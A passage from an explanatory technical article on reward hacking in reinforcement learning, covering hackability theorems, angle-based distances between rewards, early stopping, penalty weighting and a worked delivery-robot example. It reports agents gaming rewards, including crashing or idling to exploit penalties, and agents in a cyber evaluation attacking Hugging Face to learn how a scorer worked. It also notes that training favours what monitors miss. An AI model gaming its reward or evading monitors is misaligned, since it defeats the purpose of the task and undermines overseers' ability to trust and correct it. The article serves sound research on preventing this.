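true: v·(u − v) = u·v − 1

If u and v differ, u·v is below 1, so the proxy return rises and the true return falls. If they are the same, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The argument works only if the starting policy can change slightly in any direction, which is true of any policy that gives every action some probability.

The theorem also applies when a designer considers only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Both sets are much smaller, but they still contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

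The theorem covers cost signals at any fixed weight, because a proxy penalised by a cost that depends on state and action is still an ordinary reward function. It doesn't cover the KL and chi-squared penalties, which depend on the policy's probabilities and are not linear in the occupancy measure. Those penalties can still reverse the ranking of policies. In the invented task used earlier to illustrate the chi-squared bound, the purely skilful policy scored lower than the reference, although its true reward was much higher.

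That reversal makes the designer miss an improvement but does no damage, yet the definition treats it like a harmful one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* acknowledges that this arguably makes its definition too strict. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue one. The paper suggests ignoring reversals that lose less than some amount ε of true return, or weighting reversals by how likely they are to come up in training.

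*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that a designer who knows a pair is hackable still can't tell whether the policy that training produces will do good or harm. In the three-policy example without the unlisted hack, the pair is hackable at λ = 1 once the agent can randomise, yet the policy with the highest penalised return is still to work honestly every time. An unhackable pair would guarantee that no hacking occurs, but a pair's being hackable is only weak evidence that hacking will occur.

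### What finite sets of policies allow

With finitely many policies, useful proxies exist that are unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. The proof starts from the true reward and gradually changes it towards one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Just before the first reversal, the changed reward must give the same return to two policies that the true reward ranks differently. This changes the ranking without reversing any pair, as the result requires.

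*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem also requires that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on one line, a condition the original proof used without stating. The occupancy measures of two policies always lie on one line, so the theorem does not cover a set of only two. If the true reward ranks policy A above policy B in such a set, a non-trivial proxy either ranks them the same way and is equivalent to the true reward, or reverses them and makes the pair of rewards hackable. The correction is minor, since most sets of three or more policies meet the condition.

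A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, but that number grows quickly. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million. The theorem also starts from the true reward and shows that a safe proxy exists near it. It doesn't identify that proxy for a designer who lacks the true reward.

### Measuring how far a reward points from the objective

A hackable pair is either present or absent, so it can't show whether a penalty has improved a proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the angle between two reward functions, each written as a vector with one number for every state-action pair.

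In an invented example, a reward has two components, the first for honest work and the second for using an exploit. The true reward is (1, 0), the proxy is (1, 2) and the penalty is (0, 1). Subtracting the penalty with weight λ gives a penalised proxy of (1, 2 − λ). Its angle to the true reward is 63° at λ = 0 and 0° at λ = 2. At λ = 4 the angle is 63° again, but on the other side, because the agent now gains more by avoiding the exploit than by doing honest work.

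The angle also gives "opposite to the objective" an exact meaning. A reward points against the objective if the angle exceeds 90°, and is its exact opposite at 180°. No penalty weight takes this example past 90°, because the cost does not penalise honest work. If the cost instead penalised honest work as much as the exploit, it would be (1, 1). The angle would then be 90° at λ = 1, and at λ = 2 the penalised proxy would be (−1, 0), the exact opposite of the true reward.

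A penalty can bring the angle between the proxy and the true reward to 0° only if the proxy's error is a multiple of the cost. The cleaning gridworld was built to meet this condition, with a proxy equal to the true reward plus the cost. In an example with an unlisted exploit as a third coordinate, the true reward is (1, 0, 0), the proxy is (1, 2, 1) and the cost is (0, 1, 0). The proxy starts 66° from the true reward, and the best weight, λ = 2, reduces the angle only to 45°.

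Comparing raw rewards can be misleading, so Karwowski and colleagues first remove the parts of each reward that can't affect the ranking of policies. For example, in a problem with one state and two actions, the rewards (11, 10) and (10, 11) are only about 5° apart as vectors, yet they favour opposite actions. The agent must always take one action or the other, so the 10 points they share make no difference. Subtracting each vector's average leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are 180° apart.

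In general, the occupancy measures of all policies lie in a flat space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The method projects both rewards onto the directions within that space and measures the angle between the projections. An angle of 0° means that the two rewards rank all policies identically. The two-number example above assumes that the rewards are already projected. Projecting the three-policy example gives an angle of 74° with no penalty, 60° at λ = 0.5 and 0° at λ = 2. The angle at λ = 0.5 is still large because it reflects the random mixtures that the comparison of three fixed policies left out.

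### Why the true return rises and then falls

The geometry explains a pattern seen earlier in chatbot training, where the true score first rose with the proxy and then declined. Suppose the agent's possible behaviours fill a diamond with corners at (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −3), and training starts at the centre with random behaviour. As before, the true reward is (1, 0) and the proxy is (1, 2).

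Training first moves the agent in the direction of the proxy until it meets the edge of the diamond at (1, 2), where the proxy return is 5 and the true return is 1. The agent can't go further in that direction, but it can still raise its proxy return by sliding along the edge to the corner at (0, 3). This brings the proxy return to 6 and the true return back to 0.

A penalty changes where the agent ends up. With any λ between 1 and 3, it reaches the corner at (3, 0), which has the highest true return. At λ = 4, it ends at (0, −3), and its true return is again 0. Any angle under 45° leads to (3, 0) here, so the designer doesn't need an angle of exactly 0°.

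In larger environments, the diamond becomes a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. Karwowski and colleagues show that if the projected angle is below 90° and training starts away from the boundary, the true return rises at first. Each time the training path meets a new boundary, it changes direction, and the true return may begin to fall. A smaller angle between the rewards makes a fall less likely.

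### When to stop training

Their remedy is to stop before a fall is possible. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Consider a step that makes an angle φ with the proxy. Some true reward within θ of the proxy would fall along that step if φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is less than sin θ. Since cos φ determines how fast the proxy return rises, the designer can check this condition without the true reward. Training stops when

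(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in occupancy) < |R₁| sin θ

where |R₁| is the length of the projected proxy vector. In the diamond, |R₁| is √5 and the angle is 63°, so the threshold is 2. On the way to the edge, the proxy return rises by 2.24 per unit of distance. Along the edge it rises by only 0.71, so training stops at (1, 2), where the true return is at its peak of 1.

If the rate of gain only decreases, as it does when training follows the steepest path, this stopping point also has the best worst-case return of any point on the path. A policy off the path may still be better. A penalty with λ = 2 would have given the agent a true return of 3, but it requires a cost signal that identifies the exploit, whereas early stopping requires only the angle.

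Stopping can also give up true return unnecessarily. If the true reward in the diamond were (0, 1), which is 27° from the proxy, the best outcome would be the corner at (0, 3), with a return of 3. A designer who had allowed for an angle of 63° would stop at a return of 2.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grids, grids with a cliff, trees and randomly generated transitions. They created both the true rewards and the proxies, which they set at various distances from the true rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 cases. The falls were smaller for less far-sighted agents. Early stopping prevented the fall in every case, but average losses in true return ranged from about 10 percent in the random environments to 44 percent on the cliff grids. Losses varied widely, and the median loss in the random environments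 was close to zero.

They also derive a penalty that considers all policies instead of the points on one training path. It maximises the worst-case return over every true reward within θ of the proxy, and has the form

(movement along the proxy) − tan θ × (movement at right angles to it)

In the diamond with θ = 63°, with movement measured from the centre, the penalised reward is highest at (1, 2), where early stopping also ended. Unlike a cost signal, this penalty can't lead the agent to (3, 0), because it contains no information about which departures from the proxy would be improvements.

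*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a related result for policies controlled by a single setting. Under general conditions, as the setting gives the proxy more influence, the true return either keeps moving in the same direction or reverses exactly once. A designer who can measure the true return at a few settings could therefore search for the point where it reverses. In larger environments, a training path through three or more dimensions can meet several boundaries, and the true return can fall and later recover.

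### What shaping cannot change

Potential-based shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it doesn't change how a reward ranks policies. If the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders before shaping, they still do afterwards, so shaping can't make a hackable proxy unhackable.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the complete list of changes that preserve the ranking of policies in a given environment. Two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if one can be obtained from the other by combining three operations:

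- potential-based shaping
- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- redistributing reward among the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward

Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Redistribution can change the rewards for the two outcomes from 4 and 0 to 2 and 2, because the average is 2 either way. *STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances that remove shaping and redistribution before comparing rewards. The projected angle belongs to this family, so shaping leaves it unchanged as well.

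A penalty that cures reward hacking must therefore change the reward in a way that isn't on the list. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), an added term preserves the ranking of policies for every possible base reward exactly when all policies are optimal under the added term alone. A designer can check a penalty by imagining an agent trained only on it. If every policy would do equally well, as with potential-based shaping, the penalty can't correct the proxy. In the three-policy example, the penalty alone gives the hack −2λ and the other policies 0, so it can change the ranking.

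Preserving the best policy is a weaker requirement than preserving the whole ranking of policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the changes to a reward function that leave the optimal policies of a particular task the same. The values of inferior actions can be altered freely, provided that these actions remain inferior. With the three original policies, honest work is best at both λ = 1 and λ = 2, but only λ = 2 reproduces the true ranking. The difference matters if training ends before the agent finds the best policy. An agent that has discovered only idling and the hack would choose the hack at λ = 1 but would be indifferent at λ = 2.

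### Working without the true reward

All these results compare the proxy with a true reward that the designer usually can't measure. Researchers have replaced that missing knowledge with several kinds of assumption, and each proof applies only where its assumption holds.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. If the angle in the diamond were assumed to be at most 10°, the threshold would be 0.39, and training would continue along the edge until the true return was back to 0.

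Some readers of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the blog post that introduced the paper, doubted that such a limit would be available in the cases that matter. One argued that proxies typically fail because they stop resembling the objective outside familiar situations. For instance, a bounty on dead snakes stopped serving its purpose once people began to farm snakes. One of the researchers replied that the projected angle gives equal weight to all states and actions. Two rewards can therefore look close on ordinary behaviour and still be far apart by this measure. The definition therefore accounts for the objection, but a designer who estimates θ from ordinary behaviour may get a figure that is much too small.

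Another reader expected the rule to stop training too early to be useful. An agent rewarded for moving right in a Mario game at first becomes more likely to fall into a pit, so the rule might have to allow for a true reward that favours falling. Someone replied that a limit on the angle can exclude such a reward. The measured losses of 10 to 44 percent support a middle view, at least for small environments where the angle is known.

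A guarantee is easier to obtain for a finite set of policies, but it may cover very little. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that, under the conditions described earlier, their repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, the reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. The true and repaired rewards therefore don't rank those two policies in opposite orders. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies the agent passes through during training.

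Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume a correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under a reference policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. They then train the agent for the worst true reward that fits this assumption. This makes the training objective the sharper form of the chi-squared bound given earlier:

rΔP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − ΔP²)

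It doesn't penalise the part of the departure that the proxy gain itself requires.

The formula has the same structure as the worst-case penalty of Karwowski and colleagues. If the designer weights each state and action by how often the reference policy visits it, the correlation r is the cosine of an angle θ, so a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 53°. ΔP is then the movement along the proxy, and √(χ² − ΔP²) is the movement at right angles to it. Dividing the formula by r gives a penalty weight of tan θ.

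The two approaches therefore differ mainly in their weights. Equal weights make the angle depend on situations that may never arise. Weights taken from the reference ignore situations the reference never visits, where the worst true reward can be arbitrarily bad, so Liu and colleagues' bound applies, like the earlier one, only to policies within the reference's range of behaviour.

In five environments, their method had better worst-case returns than the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. This is partly expected because the method trains on the worst case. It also had higher average reward with less variation over a large range of correlations, which is stronger evidence in its favour. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, a variant of the method also shows which weights produce the worst case, so a designer can see what the policy was trained to withstand.

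A designer who trains in a simulator also faces a gap between the simulator and the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the definition of a hackable pair to this case. The reward stays fixed, and exploitation means a policy change that raises the return in the simulator but lowers it in reality. On large sets of policies, such changes exist unless one of the two environments gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies alike. Even a finite set offers no general guarantee here, because return is not linear in the probabilities of moving between states. The paper therefore defines a version of exploitation with a tolerance ε and derives a planning horizon within which exploitation beyond that tolerance can't occur.

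*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers how much information about the true reward a proxy must carry. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy does worse than one following a policy chosen without any information about the objective, unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits. However, for any amount of information, there is a proxy that improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This agrees with the advice in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* to restrict the policies an agent can adopt or the amount of optimisation it performs.

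## Setting the weight and testing the reward

None of these proofs gives the weight of a penalty, so a designer has to set it using arithmetic and tests on the task itself. A hypothetical delivery robot can show how. The robot carries parcels to a door 20 metres away by the permitted route and moves one metre per step. An attempt ends when the robot delivers, collides with something, or has taken 60 steps. It receives 5 for a delivery, and loses 0.1 for each step and c for a collision. It also gains 1 for each metre it advances along its route and loses 1 for each metre it retreats. When the attempt ends, the program subtracts the net progress reward, so the progress rewards guide learning without changing the total for any attempt. Rewards are not discounted at first.

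### The smallest and largest workable weight

The designer knows of one exploit. The permitted route takes 20 steps and ends in a collision 1 percent of the time. A shortcut through a crowded courtyard takes 12 steps but ends in a collision 10 percent of the time. If collisions come on the last step, the average returns are

permitted route: 0.99 × 5 − 0.01c − 2 = 2.95 − 0.01c

courtyard: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1c − 1.2 = 3.3 − 0.1c

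The shortcut is no longer worth taking once c exceeds about 3.9. A robot that stands still for all 60 steps loses 6, so the permitted route is worth taking only if c is below 895.

That range applies to a robot that has already learned the route. Suppose a robot still learning it delivers in 30 percent of attempts, collides in 50 percent and runs out of time in the rest, taking 30 steps on average. Its average return is −1.5 − 0.5c, which is higher than the return from standing still only if c is below 9.

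| Behaviour | c = 2 | c = 7 | c = 10 | c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted route, trained robot | 2.93 | 2.88 | 2.85 | −7.05 |
| Courtyard, trained robot | 3.10 | 2.60 | 2.30 | −96.70 |
| A beginner's attempt | −2.50 | −5.00 | −6.50 | −501.50 |
| Crashing on the first step | −2.10 | −7.10 | −10.10 | −1,000.10 |
| Standing still | −6.00 | −6.00 | −6.00 | −6.00 |

Of these four values, only 7 works throughout training. At 2, the trained robot cuts through the courtyard, and a beginner does best by crashing at once. At 10, the beginner does best by standing still, and at 1,000 the trained robot does too.

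A designer who wants a high final crash penalty, c, can start low and raise it as the robot improves. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests this for self-driving cars. It also suggests choosing the final value by finding the crash risk at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying put. With c = 10, a certain delivery returns 3, a crash halfway returns −11 and standing still returns −6. The robot therefore gains by setting out unless it would crash in more than about 64 percent of attempts. If the designers will accept only one crash in a thousand attempts, c must be about 9,000. A robot that crashes in 1 percent of attempts would then stand still, as it should under that limit.

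### Ending the attempt early, or never starting

With c = 10, the time charge also has to stay below about 0.79, or the best policy is to crash. At 1 per step, even a flawless delivery returns 5 − 20 = −15, while driving into the nearest wall on the first step returns −11.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the same effect in a simulated pendulum, where optimisation converged on letting the pendulum fall because that ended the episode and stopped the per-step penalties. It mentions two remedies, a penalty for ending early and a bonus for every step the episode continues. For the robot, an early-ending penalty c above 14 would make the delivery better than the crash. The bonus needs more care because, at 1.2 per step, the robot would earn a net 0.2 per step and could get 12 by standing still for 60 steps, compared with 9 for a delivery.

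The sign of the ordinary reward therefore matters. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) derives a general version of this result for idealised agents, which seek termination if their rewards are negative and avoid it if they are positive. The learning program can also add a bias towards stopping or continuing. Many programs that learn a reward from demonstrations wrongly give end states a value of zero, and *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test for this. The test uses two tiny environments in which the agent can continue or stop early. Every reward is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, so a program biased towards stopping does well only in the second.

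An agent learns to stand still when the penalty is too high for its present skill. At c = 10, a beginner raises its average return from −6.5 to −6 by giving up, but then misses the practice that would have raised it to 2.85. This is how the agent in the Minecraft building task learned never to place a block. Because the return improves both when an agent gives up and when it crashes on purpose, the designer should also log the length of each attempt. Crashing on purpose shortens attempts to a step or two, while giving up makes them all run to the time limit.

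### The tests, in order

**Summing the reward round a closed loop shows whether the penalty is large enough.** If the designer had set the penalty at only 0.5 per metre of retreat, a step forward and back would earn 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The robot could make 20 round trips, still deliver within 60 steps, and collect 6 extra points. Any retreat penalty above 0.8 makes the loop lose points.

Before training, the designer writes at least one honest policy, one idle policy and one policy for each known exploit by hand, then calculates the total reward each would receive. For example, if the program did not take back the progress rewards at the end, then with c = 10 a robot that crashed halfway would receive 10 − 1 − 10 = −1, which is higher than the −6 for standing still.

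Published rewards contain the same mistake. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could do the calculation for nine rewards from papers on self-driving, and seven gave the crash a higher return. They then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward gave a higher return for staying parked. Even under the strictest reward, the car could crash about 2,000 times as often as they roughly estimated a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would. One of the nine, however, came from a racing game and was never claimed to meet road standards.

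Scripts can also expose exploits that nobody has trained an agent to find. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers scripted policies for a simulated humanoid whose rewards were meant to encourage walking and crawling. The scripts scored about as well as the best trained agents by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place.

If recordings of earlier attempts exist, the designer can check whether the reward ranks the successful attempts above the failures. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses this comparison to measure how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences, but warns that the result may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Agreement on recordings is also weak evidence about behaviour that isn't in them. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a learned reward can have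 a low error on its test data and still produce a bad policy, mainly because training takes the agent away from that data.

The designer trains several robots at each of several values of c, including some outside the calculated range, because runs that should fail help in interpreting the runs that succeed. If a robot trained at c = 2 never uses the courtyard, it probably hasn't discovered the shortcut, so good behaviour at c = 10 is weak evidence that the charge works.

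Changing the settings calls for a new sweep. If the designer introduces a discount factor of 0.9, and switches the progress rewards to the discounted potential-based form so that they still don't affect which route is better, the smallest penalty that makes the courtyard route not worth taking rises from 3.9 to about 30. This is because the delivery reward loses much more of its value over 20 steps than over 12.

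**The designer can track a measure of the true objective that training never uses.** For the robot, this could be recipients' reports of whether the parcel arrived intact and whether anyone had to jump out of the way. If the designer uses these reports to choose c, judging the result requires a fresh set.

People who judge an agent's behaviour from video may miss important details. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated trained agents on task completion. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's own scores at 0.78 on a set of object-handling tasks, but at only 0.36 on patient-care tasks. One agent that was supposed to scratch an itch scored well, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A force sensor would record such pressure much more reliably than a camera.

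The designer should also test any judge that supplies part of the reward by changing things that shouldn't affect its score, such as the lighting in a video of the delivery. If the robot trains in a simulator, the designer should vary the simulator's minor details in the same way. If a small change in floor friction removes the robot's advantage over an earlier version, the advantage probably came from a quirk of the simulator. Someone has to check that the altered cases still deserve the same score, because a drop in score isn't evidence of a flaw if the change made the task harder.

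When a trained robot does something odd, Knox and colleagues recommend estimating the return of the recorded attempt, then removing the odd behaviour with as few edits as possible and estimating the return again. If the edited version has a lower return, the reward probably has a loophole.

**Testing for new exploits after each repair.** Once collisions carry a large penalty, the robot may learn to drive straight at people so that they step aside. This avoids collisions, and the reward contains no term for frightening people. If the designer adds a reward of 0.5 each time the robot gives way to a pedestrian, the robot could repeatedly approach and back away from the same person, gaining 0.3 each time after the time penalty. The designer therefore needs to repeat the closed-loop test after each repair.

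Fixes to a reward can also count the same harm twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is penalised for a collision and again for the repairs to its own bodywork. The overlap makes it hard to tell how large the total penalty for a collision is.

### How designers choose rewards in practice

Few designers seem to follow a procedure like this. Knox and colleagues corresponded with the teams behind ten papers on self-driving, and all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 specialists in reinforcement learning and found that 92 percent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

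Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training or research experience in the field design a reward for a small grid. The agent's true score is the number of steps it spends not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The designer sets just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Even so, 53 percent of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart.

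The usual mistake was to rate how good each situation was and forget that the agent adds up the ratings. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative numbers for the other two situations. The best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. Adding up the reward for standing still would have revealed the problem.

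Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for this task and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Of the 22 participants whose work allowed the comparison, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm.

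Language models now do some of this work by writing a reward, training an agent on it and revising the reward based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such methods and found that extra rounds helped less and less, probably because later rounds mostly adjust weights. On the humanoid tasks, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75 percent of the available reward, and raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined two methods on 20 dexterous manipulation tasks and found specification gaming in 10.4 percent of the rewards from one and 4.7 percent from the other. Automation makes it easier to try many weights, but the search still selects whatever raises the score it is given.

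### Rewards that fail when the agent improves

A reward that passes every test with one agent can still fail with a more capable one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) paired nine flawed proxies with true rewards in four simulated environments, including the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks described earlier. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward.

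In four of those cases the fall was sudden. On the motorway, smaller networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars, and only networks above a certain size blocked the slip road. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have given a clear warning either, because it was positive in most of the environments.

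Pan and colleagues also tested whether simple detectors could spot the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported did little better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

These experiments used small networks by today's standards, and later work on language models supports only part of the pattern. Further reinforcement learning increased specification gaming in the comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. But cheating rates in CheatBench differed widely among current agents, so capability can't be the only cause. A designer should at least repeat the weight sweep with the most capable agent that will use the reward.

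### Whether repairs can keep up

The argument against patching exploits one by one is that people find and repair them slowly, while each generation of agents searches more widely. A delivery robot has a limited number of ways to cheat, but an agent that writes code and uses the internet has more than anyone could list. Adding a monitor doesn't solve this, because its score becomes part of the reward and training then favours whatever the monitor misses. On this view, the intended behaviour never had the highest reward. Penalties only make the higher-reward alternatives harder to reach, and a strong enough optimiser will eventually reach one.

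One reply is to automate the defence as well. Baldo and colleagues partly do this by having a language model write new penalties during training. A monitor can also record every exploit that earlier agents found and test each new agent against all of them. These measures make the defence faster, but the monitor still lacks information. An agent can get as much feedback from the reward as its training budget allows, while the monitor depends on people to decide whether an unfamiliar behaviour is a hack or a clever solution.

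A more practical reply is that many exploits are not subtle, and designers often fail to use information they already have. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. Even without a perfect reward function, a monitor with ordinary rules of conduct could have flagged an attack on an outside company as wrong. This would have helped only if the monitor's output affected the reward or the monitor could stop the run.

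Designers can also remove some of the incentive to cheat. If the door is locked, the delivery robot can't earn its 5 points honestly. The designer could let it report the problem and end the attempt without further penalty. But at c = 10, a beginner loses 6.5 points on average by trying, so it would report a locked door whether or not the door was locked. The report should count only if a sensor on the door confirms it.

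Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, not as something the agent should take literally. Suppose the robot trained in a building without stairs, and its reward has no penalty for driving down them. If it took the reward literally, it would treat driving down stairs as permitted. Under their approach, it would remain uncertain about stairs and plan cautiously, even though nobody had listed stairs as a danger. The experiment by Booth and colleagues gives this approach some support, since many participants wrote rewards that were right only for the easier layouts. However, someone still has to supply the possible objectives that the robot considers, and if the real one is missing, the robot's caution may be misplaced.

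The argument against patching is therefore strongest for agents whose abilities keep growing and whose work is hard to check. If a delivery robot has a fixed body and works in one building for people who can say whether their parcels arrived, its designer may well manage to patch every exploit worth using.
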